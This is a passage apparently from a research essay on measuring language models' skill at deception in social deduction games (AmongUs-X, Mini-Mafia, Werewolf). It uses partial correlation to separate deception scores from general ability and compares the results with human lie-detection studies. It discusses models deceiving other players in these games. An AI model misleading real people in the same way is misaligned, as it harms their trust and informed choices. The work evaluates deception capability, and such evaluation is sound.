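Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two deception measures, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with the measure of general ability. In the invented table, adjusting for the villager win rate lowers the correlation between the mafioso win rate and the replay effect from 0.60 to 0.55. If those two measures had instead correlated at 0.50 with each other and at 0.75 and 0.65 with the memory test, adjusting for the memory test would have lowered their correlation to 0.02.

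The same formula helps to interpret AmongUs-X self-play. Mirakhor describes the impostors' win rate there as essentially flat with respect to suspicion change, but the published correlation is 0.65, higher than the 0.60 for kills and survival. This is weak evidence that wins measure deception, because self-play makes impostors look better when their model is poor at detection. Adjusting for detection skill reduces the correlation to about 0.15.

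Adjusting for general ability can also remove too much. Remembering a false story and predicting what a listener will notice are part of both deceiving well and general ability. A score that disappears after adjustment may still predict which models can mislead people, but it doesn't show a skill beyond what a general benchmark would have predicted. Adjusting for an unreliable benchmark removes too little, because some of the general ability stays in the score.

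### Liars and lie detectors among people

Psychologists have studied whether good liars are also good at spotting lies. If one ability underlies both skills, a high correlation between impostor and crewmate results wouldn't count against the validity of a deception score.

*Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) reviews the trio's 2012 experiment, in which people tried to deceive each other and to detect deception in a live task. Better liars were also better detectors, and this link was apparently unrelated to general or emotional intelligence. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015) replicated the link between the two skills. Two earlier studies had found no such link, possibly because their participants didn't interact.

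The finding may not carry over to language models. In both of the interactive experiments, people who took longer to answer when lying were easier to catch, so part of the skill was controlling hesitation. A text game usually contains no such cue. General ability is also a more obvious explanation for models, because they differ so widely in it. The correlation of +0.63 between wins as mafioso and wins as villager in Mini-Mafia therefore isn't evidence of a specific skill at deception unless it remains after adjusting for scores on general benchmarks.

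People are poor lie detectors on average. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges, who correctly classified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, or 54% overall. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (d′) was only 0.20, and their criterion of 0.18 means they were somewhat reluctant to call a statement a lie.

People differ little in their ability to detect lies. According to *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018), a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo with 12,704 judges put the reliability of people's detection scores at 0.13 by one method and 0.22 by another. A person who did well on one set of statements was only slightly more likely than others to do well on another. Even at a reliability of 0.22, a detection score couldn't be expected to correlate above √0.22, or 0.47, with anything else. People differed more in how easy their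 lies were to detect.

Language models differ far more than people do in how well they detect deception. In He and colleagues' Werewolf games, GPT-5 Mini cast 77% of its village-side votes for a werewolf and Qwen3-1.7B cast 16%, while random voting would have scored about 40%. The choice of judge can therefore matter as much as the choice of liar in experiments with models, whereas a psychologist studying people can recruit almost any group of judges and attribute most of the variation in the results to the liars.
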